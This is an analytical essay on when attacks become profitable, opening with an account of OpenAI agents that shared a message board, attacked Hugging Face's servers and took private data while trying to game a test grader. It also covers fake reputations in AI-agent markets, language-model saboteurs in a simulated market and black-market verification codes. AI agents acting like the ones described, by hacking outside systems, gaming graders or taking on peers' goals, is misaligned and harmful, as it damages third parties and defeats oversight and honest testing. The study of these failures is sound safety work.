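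Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When the attack took off, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90 percent of them joined in.

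Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An agent with an impossible task scores nothing if it works honestly, so it loses nothing by trying something else. OpenAI also paid for the computing, so trying cost the agent nothing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can get.

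Agents came to the board because of impossible tasks, but most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the grader. Of the 100 that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 had this motive. By then the agents already had a way to produce the correct string for any task, but they believed, from the published description of ExploitGym, that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw and would fail them if they hadn't.

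The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected its own agents to the attack the next day, about a week after the attack peaked. The agents' scores didn't improve, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how they had obtained the string.

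### A threshold made of belief

The attack is an odd case for the break-even condition because its true payoff was zero. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) explains the attack by what the agents expected. A mean field game models a large population in which each member responds to the population as a whole rather than to particular members.

Let π (pi) be the probability, in an agent's view, that the grader checks how it got the answer. If there is no check, the answer passes anyway, and attacking can only get the agent caught. If there is a check, the answer fails unless the attack turns up a way to make it pass. Attacking is worthwhile when

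π × (ψ + εaM) > (1 − π) × η

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| η (eta) | rate at which an agent expects attackers to be caught and score zero |
| ψ (psi) | rate at which an attacker can secure a pass for itself |
| a | rate at which attackers as a group find a method that works for everyone |
| M | largest number of agents on the board at one time |
| ε (epsilon) | how much an agent values the benefit to the others |

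Solving for π gives the threshold:

π > η ÷ (η + ψ + εaM)

If η is 1 and ψ is 0.5, the threshold without any collective benefit is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. With a collective term εaM of 2.5, it falls to 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. An agent that puts the chance of a check at 50% would stay out if it cared only about its own score, but might join if it also counted the benefit to the group. Graber proves that no agent in the model attacks below the threshold. Some may attack above it, but the formula doesn't give the number.

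According to the formula, agents gain more from interfering with the check the more firmly they believe in it, which is awkward for anyone who runs such tests.

Graber then compared the model with the published timeline of 1,206 agents. For 32 hours on 9 and 10 July, about 22 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Over the next 13 hours or so, the share rose to 92 percent. This jump looks like imitation, or like a bank run, in which each person who joins gives the next one more reason to join.

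But the model fits the timeline best without imitation. During those days, a few agents made six discoveries that made attacking more useful and posted them where everyone could read them. In one of the best-fitting versions, the collective term is zero, so the agents don't affect one another. Each discovery doubles ψ, which lowers the threshold for everyone, and agents differ in how strongly they believe in the check. The last column below uses Graber's spread of beliefs from that version.

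| Discoveries so far | Belief needed to attack | Share of agents with a stronger belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 19% |
| 1 | 83% | 21% |
| 2 | 71% | 26% |
| 3 | 56% | 35% |
| 4 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 | 24% | 67% |
| 6 | 14% | 85% |

The differences in belief spread out the rush, as differences in attackers' costs would. When Graber gave every agent the same belief and immediate news of the six discoveries, the versions that matched the real number of attackers had at least 260 joining in a single hour, compared with 100 in the busiest hour of the real incident. Delays in hearing the news can also spread out the rush, but no version that relied on delays alone reproduced the 32 hours at about 22 percent.

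This is decent evidence that imitation wasn't necessary, but it doesn't rule imitation out. Graber fed the times of the discoveries into the model and chose the spread of beliefs to match the timeline, and nobody has measured what the agents believed. The version in the table also levels off at about 83 percent participation, below the actual 92 percent. OpenAI reports that agents influenced one another's reasoning and sometimes adopted one another's goals. Of the 100 agents in the busiest hour, 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents as generally inclined to help peers. A model that omits these influences can reproduce the totals and still be wrong about why particular agents joined.

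The finding about payoff is firmer because it doesn't depend on the fit. An attack could start as long as it seemed useful to the agents, who were working from a public document that described a stricter grader than the real one. OpenAI's staff could have read their own grading code, seen that an attack would gain nothing, and wrongly concluded that no agent had a reason to attack.

Graber considers three ways to have kept the agents below the threshold. Announcing that nobody checks would have worked, but the test could then not detect cheating. Raising the perceived risk of being caught also helps. With η at 4 instead of 1, the thresholds in the first example rise from 0.67 to 0.89 and from 0.25 to 0.57. But agents have to believe in the risk, and these agents had watched others attack for days without consequence. Graber prefers to keep whatever the grader reads out of the agents' reach.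 Then ψ and a are both zero and the threshold is 1, so an agent gains nothing by attacking and only risks being caught, however strongly it believes in the check.

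## Markets in which AI agents trade

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score. Other AI agents already buy and sell data, computing and software services for real money, often without a person reviewing each purchase. Like marketplaces for people, these markets have ratings and escrow, but a typical payment is about a cent and a new identity costs even less.

### One purchase, step by step

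Suppose a company's agent wants to pay another agent to translate a contract. It looks for one in ERC-8004, a public register of agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. (An ERC is a proposed standard for programs on Ethereum.) Each entry should point to a file that describes what an agent offers and how to reach it. The register opened in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted about 173,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) put the number at more than 550,000 by October. Most of the entries that Xiong and colleagues examined were placeholders, and only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed at least one service.

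The buyer's agent then checks the provider's record. ERC-8004 lets anyone except an agent's owner or operator post a score for that agent, without showing that they bought anything from it. By May the register held about 155,000 scores.

For a small purchase, the agent can pay through x402. The provider's server answers the agent's request with a price and HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent repeats the request with a signed permission to take the money, and an intermediary called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain. The money is usually USDC, a digital token meant to be worth a dollar. Neither side has to open an account with the other, but x402 doesn't check the quality of the service.

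For a $20 payment, the agent may prefer escrow under *ERC-8183*, a draft standard by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026). The buyer puts the money in a smart contract and names a provider, an evaluator and a deadline. After the provider submits the work, only the evaluator can release the money or reject the work. If the evaluator does nothing, the buyer can get the money back after the deadline. The evaluator may be the buyer, a third party or a program that runs a fixed check.

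Figures on the use of ERC-8183 are hard to find. Those for x402 are plentiful but inconsistent. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected data on 66 million payments from 157 days between March and August 2026. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports more than 138 million payments on Base, a low-cost blockchain linked to Ethereum. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts only 11.64 million on Base, worth $639,049. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), monthly volume peaked in late 2025 and had fallen by May 2026.

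None of these counts is a good measure of real trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who benefits from a high count can produce payments almost for free, because the facilitator pays the transaction fee and nothing on the blockchain shows who controls the two accounts. Repeat business may be more informative. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers that Ramji and colleagues found in the 90 days to 21 June paid anyone in the next 30 days.

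### When the evaluator gets it wrong

With escrow, the buyer has to trust the evaluator instead of the provider. In an online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant described a provider who secretly controls the evaluator's account. The provider approves its own work and collects the money, the buyer gets nothing, and the record looks like that of any completed job.

Sun and colleagues tested the escrow program on jobs whose results a program can check, for a survey of agent markets also titled *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). When an operator could approve or reject work at will, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. When a program did the checking and providers could start the check themselves, the escrow paid for every correct submission and no wrong ones. The escrow program followed its rules throughout, including when it paid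 for wrong work. The researchers chose these cases to expose failures, so they don't show how often escrow fails in practice.

A program can't check a translation in this way, so an evaluator has to judge its quality. Sun and colleagues asked AI models to rate 120 answers, of which people had already rated 72 below standard and 48 good enough.

| Evaluator | Poor answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
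|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

Operators of content filters face the same trade-off between letting bad items through and blocking good ones. If Qwen3.6 Plus judged $20 jobs at these rates, poor work would earn $4.44 on average and good work $9.58. Good work would be more profitable only if it cost less than about $5.14 more to produce than poor work. A translator who spent $12 doing the job well would lose money on average, while one who spent a few cents producing something worthless would make a profit. Worthless work would presumably pass less often than the poor answers in this test, some of which fell just short of the standard.

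### What it costs to fake a reputation

Crapis and colleagues suggest that an escrow contract could reject providers whose reputation is too low. A high score would then be worth money. Xiong and colleagues calculated that posting a score on Base costs about $0.0027 in fees. For the median agent they examined, one perfect score is enough to raise the average above 90 out of 100.

If an agent has n scores with an average of m, the number of perfect scores it needs to reach an average of t is

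n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t)

An agent whose ten scores average 80 can reach 90 by adding ten perfect scores, which cost 2.7 cents in total. Honest ratings raise the price of this manipulation only in proportion to their number. ERC-8004 doesn't limit scores to 100, so a single score can move any average. An agent with 1,000 scores that average 50 can reach 90 with one score of 40,090, and a rival can ruin its average just as cheaply with one large negative score.

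The median agent on Base had received 70 cents through x402, 259 times the cost of the fake score. The 70 cents is what the agent had earned so far, not what a better rating would add, so the ratio doesn't measure the return on faking a score. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether higher scores bring in customers.

People still fake agents' review scores. On Base, 90.6 percent of reviewers had received their first funds from a source that also funded other reviewers, which Xiong and colleagues treat as a sign of fake identities. Without those reviewers' scores, 86.8 percent of the rated agents would have no score. Shared funding isn't proof, since one service can legitimately fund many people's accounts. But 93.8 percent of the reviewers had never sent a USDC payment of the kind x402 uses, so they probably hadn't used x402 to buy anything from the agents they rated.

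These ratings seem to have been unreliable within four months of the register's opening, when most agents had earned next to nothing, rather than protecting buyers for years and then collapsing. Some of the fakers may have expected a later reward, such as a good position if the market grew. Each fake score cost only a quarter of a cent, so they needed little incentive.

### Do agents make failure sharper?

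The best-measured reason to expect abrupt failures in these markets is that identities cost almost nothing. The phone-verified accounts that spammers bought in 2014 cost up to 50 cents each, almost 200 times as much as a fake score on Base. Attackers all pay about the same fee, so a small rise in what a fake reputation earns could attract many of them at once.

It is less certain that agents built on the same model will act alike. If most buyers run on one model, a sales message that fools one of them could work on nearly all, so a seller could reuse it. Shared errors would also weaken a panel of evaluators. If each of three evaluators wrongly approves 20 percent of bad work and their errors are independent, a majority vote approves about 10 percent. If all three make the same errors, the vote still approves 20 percent. Sun and colleagues warn that agents can make linked errors because they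 share models, tools or sources.

The choice of model affects behaviour. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, cite an experiment with shared funds in which ordinary language models contributed at rates of 69 to 94 percent and reasoning models at 27 to 63 percent. This suggests that behaviour across a market could change if many owners switched models in the same month. The experiment doesn't show that copies of one model would all start cheating at the same payoff.

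The idea that a discovery would spread through a market in minutes is conjecture. In the Hugging Face incident, the rush to join took about 13 hours, even though the agents shared a message board. Agents that compete for money have a reason to keep a profitable trick to themselves. But anyone can read the payments on a public blockchain, so an agent that watches them might be able to copy a trick without being told about it.

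### Making fake customers spend real money

Ramji and colleagues at Circle, the company that issues USDC, designed Anduin to rate providers by the payments they have received. Their problem was that a provider can create a thousand fake customers and use them to pay itself. The provider still controls the money, so its only cost is the fees.

One common defence is to recommend shops that a buyer's fellow customers also use. For example, if a buyer pays a weather service whose other customers also pay a map service, the map service gets a good rating. An attacker can beat this defence by having each fake customer pay the weather service a tiny amount and then pay the attacker's own shop.

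Anduin considers both the number of those fellow customers and how much they spent. Each payment can carry only as much trust as the sum paid. If the buyer has paid the weather service $4, and another customer has paid $8 to it and $8 to the map service, the simplest version gives the map service a score of 4, the smallest payment in the chain linking it to the buyer. A thousand fake customers who each pay the weather service a tenth of a cent can add at most 1 to the score of the attacker's shop, because their payments total $1. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake score can't exceed what the attacker has paid to honest providers, however many identities the attacker creates.

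The paper tested several rating methods on 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time, and calculated the cost of putting a fake provider at the top of every buyer's list. The last row shows the best method, which gives extra weight to providers that several fellow customers have chosen.

| Rating method | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | How often the top choice was the provider the buyer paid next |
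|---|---|---|
| Fellow customers' spending at the shop | $0.02 | 12.1% |
| Number of fellow customers | $358 | 23.2% |
| Anduin, best version | $8,259 | 22.8% |

Anduin therefore makes the attack 23 times as expensive as counting fellow customers does, with almost no loss of accuracy. The attack costs about 20 percent of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days, so an attacker would have to divert roughly 18 days of their spending to break even.

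A single large buyer is much less safe. The biggest had spent $12,612 in the 90 days, about $140 a day, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, a little over two days' spending. But taking first place doesn't guarantee a sale, since most buyers in the test chose another provider.

The $8,259 price of attacking Anduin isn't directly comparable to the $0.0027 that Ramji and colleagues cite from Xiong and colleagues. The smaller figure is the price of changing one agent's public score, whereas Anduin gives every buyer a different list. Anduin also assumes that the attacker doesn't already own a shop the buyer uses. A provider could work honestly until it has many customers and then betray them, as in the model by Gatta and colleagues. Anduin gives new buyers no ratings because they haven't paid anyone yet.

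### Capping what a dishonest group can take

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues designed, limits the payoff from fake identities. Each agent extends trust to others in dollar amounts. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the provider, either directly or through other agents. If Ann trusts Bob for $50 and Bob trusts Carla for $30, Ann can pay Carla up to $30. The payment ties up that trust until Ann reports on the work. A good report frees it and adds direct trust from Ann to Carla equal to the payment. A bad report destroys the trust the payment used.

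Suppose honest agents extend $50, $30 and $20 of trust to members of a dishonest group. Any payment from an honest agent to the group has to use some of this $100, so honest agents can never have more than $100 at risk with the group at once. This limit stays the same whether the group has three identities or 10,000, and however highly its members rate one another. If a marketplace instead allowed $100 of payments to each well-rated identity, 10,000 identities could take $1 million.

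Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the cap limits losses at any one moment, not the total stolen over time. If buyers don't notice bad work before the reporting deadline, the trust becomes available again, and a group that gets away with this five times can take $500. The group could also raise the cap to $200 by first doing $100 of honest work that satisfies its buyers.

New providers can buy initial trust from designated members by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust they receive. A thief who pays $10 to enter therefore only breaks even after taking $10 from the first victims. The thief loses that trust if the victims complain, but can otherwise steal again at a profit. So the fee deters theft only where buyers can recognise bad work in time.

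Dishonest buyers can also abuse the reports by complaining about good work, which destroys trust between honest agents. With a limit of ten links between buyer and provider, each dollar the dishonest buyers pay to honest agents can destroy at most $9 of that trust.

AgentValve also turns away many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a network of 1,055 agents built from Ethereum transactions. Even under the loosest limits they report, only 50 of 100 payments went through, and 44 of the others failed because no route had enough trust. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with many more connections, all 100 went through. Each payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 to process, so AgentValve makes little sense for one-cent purchases.

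### A simulated market under attack

Ng and Shen compared eight ways of running a market of language-model agents. Each of 18 agents produced one of three goods and needed to trade for the other two. A unit cost 1 point to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and give nothing back. All the agents were told to care only about their own points.

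After 50 rounds the researchers added four agents programmed to cheat every time. They added four more after 100 rounds and eight after 150. By then, 16 of the 34 agents were cheats. The table shows how many points the average honest agent earned.

| Rule | First 50 rounds | Last 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation: a neutral program carries out the trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
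| Rewiring: agents can drop trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance: an automatic regulator fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did best, probably because it was free and neither side could cheat once both had agreed to use it. Four of the seven added rules did worse than messages alone. Contracts were one of them, with 2,717 trades compared with 12,563 with messages alone. The agents rejected many contracts or let them expire, and broke about a fifth of those that came due.

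Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed cheats with language models and tried six sets of instructions for sabotaging the mediated market. The most harmful instructions were to make tempting offers and not honour them, and to create distrust between trading partners by citing real trades and adding claims about motives that nobody could check. Honest agents earned 13.3 percent less than with the programmed cheats, but the market kept working.

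That result is weaker evidence about mediation than it seems. Honest agents also made a profit under the seven other rules when programmed cheats made up nearly half of the market, so none of those markets collapsed either. Ng and Shen also ran each version only once. Their first set of sabotage instructions raised honest agents' earnings by 14 percent, which they attribute to the extra trade the saboteurs brought. If that gain was partly due to chance, the 13.3 percent loss could be as well.

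A simulation like this can still show how a rule might fail, for example because agents won't sign the contracts it requires. But the operator of a real market can't use it to determine how many cheats are too many. The simulated mediator could also guarantee that both sides handed over their goods, whereas an evaluator of translations has to judge the quality of the work.

Ng and Shen decided how many cheats to add to the simulation, so the number didn't depend on what cheating earned. The programmed cheats cheated even when it didn't pay. To look for a break-even point, a researcher would keep the rules fixed, raise the value of stolen goods step by step, and count how many self-interested agents start to steal. Ng and Shen's results don't show whether that number would rise steadily or jump.

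### Deciding who may trade

Two 2025 papers by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rules for markets of AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes "sandbox economies", which designers could separate from the human economy to varying degrees. *Distributional AGI Safety* applies the idea to groups of agents that together might have abilities no single agent has. The proposals include entry rules, certified agents and circuit breakers, which pause trading when something looks wrong. Both papers are conceptual and don't test these rules in a working market.

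Separating these markets from the ordinary economy would limit the payoff from an attack. If agents can exchange only $1,000 a day of the market's currency for ordinary money, a thief who steals $1 million worth in a day can't quickly cash it out. Bank fraud is limited in a similar way by a shortage of go-betweens to move the stolen money. But honest sellers would face the same limit, which would make the market of little use to them.

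Entry rules make identities more expensive. With a $10 deposit, 10,000 fake identities would cost $100,000, but $10 is also about 14 times what the median agent on Base had earned. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a more flexible but untested version, in which the deposit can depend on an agent's record in the type of work on offer. Under their proposal, a newcomer could start with small jobs in a closed environment, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to balance protection for buyers against opportunities for newcomers.

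A certificate could tell buyers that an agent has passed an independent test. It is useful only if the agent that was tested is the one that does the work, and owners can quickly change an agent's model or instructions. Certification would also favour large suppliers that can afford repeated tests. If only two or three approved models remained in the market, more agents would share the same weaknesses, and a trick that worked on one could work on much of the market.

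Circuit breakers could help if an attack spreads over hours, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. If it spreads in minutes, a breaker would have to trip automatically, before anyone could check whether the alarm was real. False alarms would stop honest trade, and an attacker might cause them on purpose. If complaints triggered the breaker and cost as little to post as scores on Base, an attacker could post 10,000 false complaints for $27. A breaker that responded only to confirmed losses would be harder to abuse, but it would not stop the first thefts.

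## Seeing the break-even point coming

To act before the first thefts, an operator has to estimate what an attack would cost, what it would earn, and when the safety margin, the ratio of cost to earnings, will fall to one.

The break-even point depends on how much the best-placed attacker can earn. Take a marketplace that checks new sellers. A cheat who gets through can claim a $10 welcome bonus, sell $15 worth of fake reviews and take $75 from buyers before anyone complains. Most cheats could manage only one of these, but someone who can do all three earns $100 per account. If the same way of passing the check works for 100 accounts before the staff notice, it is worth $10,000 to that person.

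Some attackers also have an advantage over outsiders. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, holders of a digital token vote to settle disputed bets. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that some of these voters had money on the bets they were judging. Because they already own votes, influencing the result costs them less than it would cost an outsider.

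The cost to break should be the cost of the cheapest route, which the designers may not have thought of. Slides for the 2014 study of phone-verified Google accounts, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, describe a route that no longer works. A free text-message service gave a new phone number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. With that number, a person could claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice. Each could verify five Google accounts, so one CAPTCHA led to 25 verified accounts. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, the phone numbers cost 0.004 cents per account. An operator who assumed that every account needed its own ten-cent number would have overestimated this cost by a factor of 2,500.

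### Forecasting the date

If finding the marketplace trick costs $200,000, the safety margin is 20. How long it lasts depends on how fast the payoff is growing and the cost is falling:

months left = log₂(margin) ÷ (1 ÷ months for payoff to double + 1 ÷ months for cost to halve)

The logarithm is the number of times the margin can halve before it reaches one, about 4.3 for a margin of 20. If the payoff doubles every year because the marketplace is growing, and the cost halves every four months because software does more of the searching, the margin halves every three months and lasts about 13 months. After nine months it is still 2.5, which may look comfortable to someone who doesn't know the trend.

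None of these inputs will be exact. The table shows what happens if one or two of them are wrong by a factor of three.

| Error | True margin today | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 13 |
| Cost is a third of the estimate, or payoff is three times the estimate | 6.7 | 8 |
| Cost is three times the estimate, or payoff is a third of the estimate | 60 | 18 |
| Cost is a third of the estimate and payoff is three times the estimate | 2.2 | 3.5 |
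| Cost halves every 12 months instead of every four | 20 | 26 |
| Cost halves every 40 days instead of every four months | 20 | 5 |

A threefold error in today's attack cost or payoff moves the estimated break-even date by a little less than five months, while the same error in how fast the cost falls can double the estimated time left or cut it by more than half. Several rough measurements made the same way at different times are therefore more useful than one careful measurement.

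The operator also needs time to respond. If replacing the seller check takes six months, work has to start before the margin falls to 4. That threshold rises to 12 if either the cost or the payoff could be wrong by a factor of three, and to 36 if both could be. The marketplace with a margin of 20 is already late by that last threshold. Starting late does more harm because an attacker who has already paid for the search, like Schechter and Smith's thief, will continue at payoffs that would not have justified paying for it.

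### Black-market prices

When attackers can pay to get past a safeguard, the market price is the easiest evidence to collect. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of passing one of the most common checks, the code that a platform texts to a new user's phone. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index as a daily record for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Sellers use banks of SIM cards or virtual numbers to receive the codes, then pass them to customers.

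The researchers found 17 such sellers and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four of these at any one time and keeps others in reserve, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. A program collects each seller's prices and stock. The average gives more weight to offers with more codes available, according to COTSI's *Methodology*.

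Prices differ widely by country and platform. In the year to July 2025 a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Worldwide, a code for Meta, Grindr or Shopify cost about 8 cents, one for X or Instagram 10 cents and one for Amazon 12 cents. Telegram cost 89 cents and WhatsApp $1.02.

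A listed price can understate what an attacker pays, because some codes fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and more than 90 percent with another. If buyers also pay for failures, a working code listed at 26 cents costs $1.24 from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which many platforms have learned to recognise. Because the index gives more weight to large stocks, a seller with millions of numbers that often fail could lower the average without making attacks cheaper.

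Changes in price are harder to interpret. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code rose an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp. Accounts on these apps display a phone number, so a campaign that wants to look local needs local numbers. The researchers think influence campaigns were buying more of them, but they infer this from the timing and didn't observe the buyers.

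If they are right, the price rose while the safety margin probably fell. A 15 percent rise takes a WhatsApp code from $1.02 to about $1.17. Suppose an account is worth 50 cents to a campaign in an ordinary month and $1 just before an election. The margin, which is the price divided by the account's value, then drops from about 2 to 1.2. If the price had risen because WhatsApp improved its checks, and the payoff had stayed the same, the margin would have risen too.

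The number of fake accounts the platform finds helps show whether demand or better checks pushed up the price. It should rise with demand and fall with better checks. The sellers' stock is less useful because it can shrink in both cases. Comparing prices across platforms and countries also helps, since sellers use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms. If a country makes SIM cards harder to get, prices there should rise for nearly all platforms. If one platform improves its checks, only its own price should rise, and in many countries at once.

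A steady price isn't proof of safety either. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another country's election. A worldwide supply of accounts could have met any extra demand without a change in price. Price lists also won't reveal an attacker who has found a private way past the check.

### Bounties and timed tests

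Ways past most safeguards aren't sold openly, so the operator has to pay to find out what an attack costs. One method is to offer a reward for getting past the safeguard and raise it until somebody claims it. If the reward starts at $5,000 and doubles every month, and nobody claims it at $40,000 but somebody does at $80,000, the most efficient participant's cost is probably between those two amounts. This estimate is precise enough for the forecast above, where a twofold error moves the date by three months.

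The method works only if people try to get past the safeguard. It also fails if someone finds a way past when the reward is $10,000 but waits for a larger one. Waiting is risky when many people are competing, because someone else may claim the money first, but fairly safe when only two or three are. The operator can discourage waiting by not announcing the next increase.

To avoid a flood of worthless reports like the one curl received, the marketplace could pay a bounty to anyone who opens 100 marked test accounts within a week, since a program can count those accounts. An unclaimed bounty shows little if it is small, so the reward has to exceed the $10,000 that a criminal would earn from the trick.

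When somebody claims the reward, the operator fixes the flaw, so the price applies only to the old version. The next flaw may cost more or less than the last one. The operator can restart the reward somewhat below the last price and track the claimed amounts over the years, but each claim costs money, and claims may be too rare to show a trend.

Timed tests give results on a schedule. The operator hires several people to attack a copy of the safeguard, records their hours and adds the cost of tools and computing, much as testers have done for AI filters. Suppose four testers succeed after 12, 20, 35 and 60 hours, and a fifth gives up after 80. At $200 an hour, the fastest success cost $2,400 in labor, and the four successes averaged $6,350. The fastest result is the better estimate of the cost to break the safeguard.

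A test can also show how many times a break works, and therefore its cost per use. The testers should not warn the operator's staff in advance, and after the first success they should keep using the break until the staff notice.

Two tests aren't enough to establish a trend. If the time an attack takes falls from 40 hours to 10 in six months, it seems to be halving every three months. But if luck could make either result wrong by a factor of two, the true time may not have fallen at all, or it may have fallen sixteenfold, halving every six weeks. New testers should repeat the same task with whatever tools are current, because some of the original testers' improvement would come from what they remember.

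### Slower recovery as a warning

Prices, bounties and tests all require the operator to know what to measure. Some ecologists look for signs of coming collapse in a system's ordinary fluctuations. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explain that systems approaching certain tipping points recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern known as critical slowing down.

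Slow recovery has two measurable effects. Each day resembles the day before more closely, and disturbances accumulate because the system hasn't got over one before the next arrives. In the simplest model, a share α (alpha) of each deviation from normal remains at the next measurement, and the variance, a measure of how widely the values fluctuate, is

variance = σ² ÷ (1 − α²)

where σ is the typical size of a new disturbance. If α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance increases about fourfold although the disturbances are no larger than before.

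Overloaded enforcement could behave this way. If a platform's staff can review 100 cases a week and 80 arrive, a burst of 100 extra cases takes five weeks to clear. With 95 arriving it takes 20 weeks, and with 99 it takes almost two years. The staff may be keeping up in all three situations, so the time needed to clear a burst is a much better warning sign than the average number of cases handled.

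A platform might use the same idea to detect a rising gain from cheating before cheating takes hold. In the earlier example, staff can punish 100 cheats a week, and each punished cheat loses $1,000. Nobody cheats for long whether the gain is $200 or $950. But if 80 people try it, each has a net loss of $800 in the first case and only $50 in the second. If people give up faster when they lose more, the second burst of cheating should die out much more slowly. Scheffer and colleagues suggest testing recovery with small deliberate disturbances, and a platform could do this by moving a few reviewers to other work for a day.

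The method has worked at least once on a whole ecosystem. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and day-to-day similarity both rose before the food web changed.

Rising variance has a poor record as a warning sign elsewhere, largely because of false alarms. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) fitted a stable model and a model approaching a tipping point to each of three datasets. They then simulated each model 500 times and checked how well rising variance distinguished between the two.

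| Data behind the models | Collapses detected when 5% of stable systems cause an alarm | Stable systems that cause an alarm when 90% of collapses are detected |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 5% | 81% |
| An ice-core record of a glaciation | 5.4% | 93% |

Even with the rates in the first row, where 90 percent of collapses are detected, an operator who watches 100 safeguards, two of them near collapse, would probably catch both but also get 48 false alarms. Comparing the two fitted models directly worked better. With false alarms held to 5 percent, it detected 61, 34 and 100 percent of collapses in the three cases. But this method requires a reasonable model of how the system collapses, and few platforms have one.

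Indicators also look better than they are when researchers test them only on systems that collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) selected simulated systems that had collapsed by chance and found the same rising pattern in them, although none had been moving towards a tipping point. A platform that tests an indicator on its past disasters would make this mistake unless it also included years without a disaster. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs but have no tipping point.

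In real data, simpler measures may do as well or better. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton in nine lakes and found that most indicators did no better than chance. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five honeybee colonies that collapsed with five that survived. They scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32 and day-to-day similarity 0.48. Average temperature scored 0.57, or 0.66 with readings every 20 minutes. Ten colonies are too few to be conclusive, but the researchers also found no reliable warning in a year of simulated data, however often they sampled it.

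Unlike a beekeeper, a platform can count cases exactly and observe thousands of small disturbances a year. Recovery time therefore seems worth tracking for a review queue, mainly because the operator can see directly why recovery is slowing. Relying on variance alone would be unwise.

Measuring variance or recovery from disturbances doesn't help against attackers who wait until an attack pays. Schechter and Smith's thief doesn't search for a flaw when the margin is 5 or when it is 1.1, so the operator records no thefts in either case and has no variance or recovery to measure. If attackers' costs differ, a few will attack early, but the operator can then see the warning by counting them, without special statistics.

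### Prizes that appear overnight

Boettiger and Hastings also list sudden changes that come without statistical warning, including those caused by a large outside shock or by a condition that changes too fast to show a trend. A new prize tied to an old safeguard is such a shock, and the forecast fails too. The temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris seems to be an example. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on its readings, but hardly anyone could have made money by warming it until Polymarket began using it to settle bets on the day's highest temperature.

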